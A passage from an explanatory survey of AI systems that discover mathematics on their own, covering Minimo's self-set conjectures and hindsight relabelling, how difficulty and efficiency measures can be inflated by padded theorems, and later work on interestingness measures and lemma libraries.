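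Medical facts are harder to test this way, because a well-informed model may rightly reject a false statement about oxandrolone. Questions about invented drugs with stated properties would avoid this problem. Kansal and Jha's robustness test only reordered the wrong options, which lowered accuracy by about one point with or without reinforcement learning. This shows that the model doesn't depend much on the order of the options, but it doesn't show that the model uses the facts it names. Running the counterfactual test on both the path-trained model and the correctness-only model would show whether the path reward made the model use facts more or only mention them more.

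## Minimo: an agent that sets its own theorems

In the composition experiments, researchers chose problems that required the agent to combine steps it knew. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) let the agent choose its own problems. Their system, Minimo, starts with the axioms of a branch of mathematics and no theorems, human proofs or text. It states conjectures, tries to prove them and learns from the results. Its model is a Transformer with random starting weights and about 8.45 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

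### How the loop works

The same network writes the conjectures and guides the search for proofs. A network with random weights would almost never write a valid formula, so a program works out which symbols could come next at each point, and the network chooses among them. If the formula needs a number next, for example, the network can write zero or begin a sum, but it can't write "and". More than 90% of attempts produce a complete statement within 150 tokens.

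The agent then searches for a proof in Peano, a proof environment that lists the permitted steps at each point. The search builds a tree of partial proofs, using the network's probabilities to decide which branches to extend, and stops after 1,000 extensions. If it finds a proof, training makes that proof's steps more probable.

Poesia and colleagues measure a theorem's difficulty by the probability that the current policy gives to its proof. In bits, this is

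difficulty = −log₂(p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)

where p_i is the probability of step i. They found that less probable proofs also tend to take longer to find. Confidence rewards use the model's own probabilities too, but here a low probability raises the score, and Peano guarantees that the proof is valid.

After each batch, the researchers label the least probable 10% of proofs "hard", the most probable 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy". They train the network to write each statement when given its label, then ask it for hard statements for the next batch. Difficulty therefore determines which statements the agent practises proving, but is not added to a reward for each proof.

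### From a false conjecture to a true one

Early in training, most conjectures are false or too hard to prove. One of the paper's examples is 2 + 1 = 0. The search for a proof must fail, but along the way it applies the axioms to the left-hand side:

1. 2 + 1 is the successor of 2 + 0, by the axiom for adding a successor.
2. 2 + 0 = 2, by the axiom for adding zero.
3. Substituting 2 for 2 + 0 gives 2 + 1 = 3.

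These steps prove a theorem, though not the one the agent was trying to prove. Hindsight relabelling replaces the original goal with the statement the search reached, so the failed attempt becomes a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo removes steps that the new theorem doesn't need and skips theorems it has already seen, because otherwise facts such as 0 = 0 would fill the training data.

Suppose the policy gave the three steps probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The proof then has a difficulty of 9 bits, which might put it in the hardest tenth. The network learns both the proof and that 2 + 1 = 3 is an example of a hard statement. If training raises each probability to 0.8, the difficulty falls to 1 bit and the agent has to look for a harder statement. Schmidhuber's compression progress would reward that fall of 8 bits, whereas Minimo looks for statements that are currently difficult.

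### What changed over five rounds

Minimo ran on propositional logic, arithmetic and groups. A group is a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition. The axioms used make this operation commutative, so the results cover only commutative groups. Each domain had three runs with different random seeds, and each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures.

Conjectures from later rounds had proofs that any given version of the policy found less probable, so they were getting harder. Later policies also gave higher probabilities to proofs of new conjectures, though the gains shrank in the last rounds. The proofs of the agent's own conjectures, leaving out relabelled ones, became longer:

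| Domain | Average steps, first round | Average steps, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

The researchers tested removing only one component, hindsight relabelling. Without it, the provable conjectures became easy in all three domains and stayed easy. The agent could prove only about 10–20% of its first conjectures, so it had little to learn from. In arithmetic, the share it proved then rose sharply, but only because it was writing trivial conjectures, often 0 = 0 with unnecessary assumptions. The difficulty labels may have contributed, because the hardest tenth of a batch is labelled "hard" even when the whole batch is trivial.

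The experiments don't isolate the effect of seeking difficulty. Isolating it would require a run that keeps relabelling but requests conjectures regardless of their labels. A run that requests long statements would be the length baseline.

### Theorems written by people

Poesia and colleagues tested whether the agents' practice carried over to theorems that people had chosen. The logic theorems came from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*. The paper reports 35 of them, but its appendix lists 30, two of which are identical as printed. Another ten came from the Natural Number Game, which introduces players to proofs in Lean. The researchers picked theorems that an agent could reasonably prove without lemmas and allowed 2,000 extensions per search.

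Success rates rose on both sets during training. Only the final logic agent proved that "if and only if" is transitive, and only the final arithmetic agent proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all n and m. In Peano, the second theorem requires induction on m. The agent's proof took 12 steps for the inductive case, where a human-written proof took 7.

This is evidence of generalisation, because nobody trained the agents towards these theorems. But the sets are small, and some of the theorems are very easy, such as xy + z = xy + z, which is one level of the game. The agents may also have met simple theorems such as "A implies A" in their own practice. The comparison is with earlier versions of the same agent, so it shows that practice on self-made problems helps, but it doesn't show that hard problems help more than random ones.

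### Hard, provable and pointless

By the last round, the group-theory conjecture with the longest proof was that, for every g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). The identity, e, changes nothing when combined with another element, so both sides equal e, and the nine-step proof mostly removes unnecessary symbols.

The difficulty measure encourages such statements because every uncertain step adds bits. Nine routine steps with a probability of 0.5 each have a difficulty of 9 bits, the same as three steps with a probability of 0.125 each. An agent can therefore raise a conjecture's measured difficulty by padding it, without finding a new idea.

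Poesia and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of a library of lemmas. Minimo proves everything from the axioms, and proofs can be exponentially longer without lemmas. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) cites an extreme case from Lean's main library, where the longest proof would grow from about 600 lines to 10^104 if written out in basic terms.

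The agent needs a way to tell which theorems are worth storing, because each stored theorem adds an option at every step of the search. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate the time for a simple search as b^D, where b is the number of options per step and D is the number of steps. With 10 options, a nine-step proof takes about a billion attempts. Storing a lemma that shortens the proof to five steps raises the number of options to 11, but reduces the search to 11^5 attempts, or about 161,000. If the agent also stores 89 useless theorems, the search takes 100^5 attempts, or 10 billion, which is ten times as many as with no library.

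### Valuing a theorem by the work it saves

*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Whitammer, 2024) proposes judging a theorem by how much it helps a library compress the set of all provable statements. A good library takes few bits to write down, and many provable statements can be proved from it in a few steps. Minimo's padded conjecture would have almost no value by this measure, because it takes many symbols to state and makes hardly any other statements easier to prove.

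Nobody can compute this measure directly, so Bengio and Whitammer suggest approximations, such as how often other proofs use the theorem. LEGO-Prover's lemmas would score poorly on this, since Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that proofs used some of them but did not reuse them. Bengio and Whitammer also suggest surprise, meaning that the learner had thought the theorem unlikely to be true. This differs from Minimo's measure, because a statement can be tedious to prove even if the learner never doubted it.

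Barkeshli and colleagues suggest dividing the length of a theorem's shortest proof by the length of the theorem:

efficiency = total length of all statements in the shortest proof / length of the theorem

A high value means that a short statement can replace a long proof. But padding can also raise this measure if an agent has to calculate it from the proofs it finds. For example, an agent could prove "e·e·x = x" by starting from "x = x" and adding one e at a time. If each e, x and equals sign counts as one symbol, the three lines have 3, 4 and 5 symbols, so the efficiency is 12/5 = 2.4. With ten e's instead of two, it is 88/13 = 6.8, although the theorem is no more useful. A shorter proof would show once that five e's make no difference to any x and then use that lemma twice, but an agent without lemmas wouldn't find it.

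They also discuss tying the reward to an outside task, such as solving equations drawn at random from a large class. Theorems would then be valuable if they helped the agent solve more equations. This would bring back a task reward, but nobody would have to judge each theorem. They say that how to divide the reward among the abstractions that contributed to a solution is still an open problem.

Both papers are essays without experiments. Two other groups have tested related ideas.

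### Learning what counts as interesting

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, searched for a measure of interestingness instead of choosing one. Their environment, Fermat, lets an agent define concepts, state conjectures and send them to an automated prover. A short program scores each concept or statement, and the agent uses the scores to decide what to build on next. A language model repeatedly rewrites the best of these programs, and the researchers keep the versions that lead the agent to rediscover the most items from a fixed list. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook.

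They compared the evolved programs with measures from HR, a theory-formation system published in 2000. The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run:

| How the agent scores items | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Fewest construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
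| Equal mix of HR's measures | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Evolved programs | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved programs with shared subroutines | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

HR's best measure was simplicity, counted in construction steps, so it is a kind of length baseline. Starting from basic arithmetic, the evolved programs found more than twice as many items as this measure did. Storing useful subroutines for later programs to share made little difference. It raised the average only for runs that started from basic arithmetic, by 1.6 items, and those results had a standard deviation of 10.5 across four runs.

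The main weakness is that Tsoukalas and colleagues scored the programs on the same lists they had used to select them, so the programs may have learned what leads to those particular items. Evolving the programs on number theory and testing them on finite fields would show whether they had learned something more general. Separate provers, one for number theory and another for finite fields, did all the proofs, so the experiment also doesn't show whether better measures of interestingness make a policy better at proving theorems.

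One of HR's measures, productivity, is the share of items in the theory that the agent built using a given item, which is close to the use count that Bengio and Whitammer suggest. In the main comparison it appears only as part of the equal mix, which did worse than simplicity alone, so its own contribution is unclear. A use count also puts new theorems at a disadvantage, because they start at zero while items that the agent already builds on keep gaining. Some of the evolved programs had a similar fault, scoring equality so highly that the agent produced many redundant or empty statements about it.

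### Keeping lemmas that are hard to prove again

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) reports the closest test of a growing library. Like Minimo, its agent starts with axioms alone and learns from whatever its searches happen to prove. It works in propositional logic with three axioms and one rule, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". Proving "A implies A" takes five actions, but once that theorem is in the library, the agent can use it in one.

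To choose lemmas, the method first discards any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, substituting "A implies B" for A in "A implies A" gives a longer theorem that adds nothing. It then ranks the rest by how reliably the current policy can prove them again, estimated as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

and keeps a fixed number with the lowest values. A theorem that failed in its only attempt gets 0.33, while one that succeeded in 4 of 98 attempts gets 0.05 and comes first. The added constants stop the method from favouring theorems that have simply had one unlucky attempt.

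The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved human-written problems that the researchers had used only for evaluation. Language models also proved more with its lemmas in the prompt. This result addresses a gap that Ota and colleagues see in earlier work by Kasriel and colleagues (2025), which also reused discovered theorems but asked a language model whether they looked useful. Helping another system prove more is much stronger evidence of usefulness than a language model's opinion.

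Still, the selection rule rewards difficulty and generality, not the number of proofs that a lemma shortens. It can also keep theorems padded with unnecessary assumptions. For example, "B implies (A implies A)" doesn't need B, but the rule wouldn't discard it in favour of "A implies A", because no substitution into "A implies A" produces it. This example probably wouldn't rank highly, because it is easy to prove again, but a longer padded theorem might.
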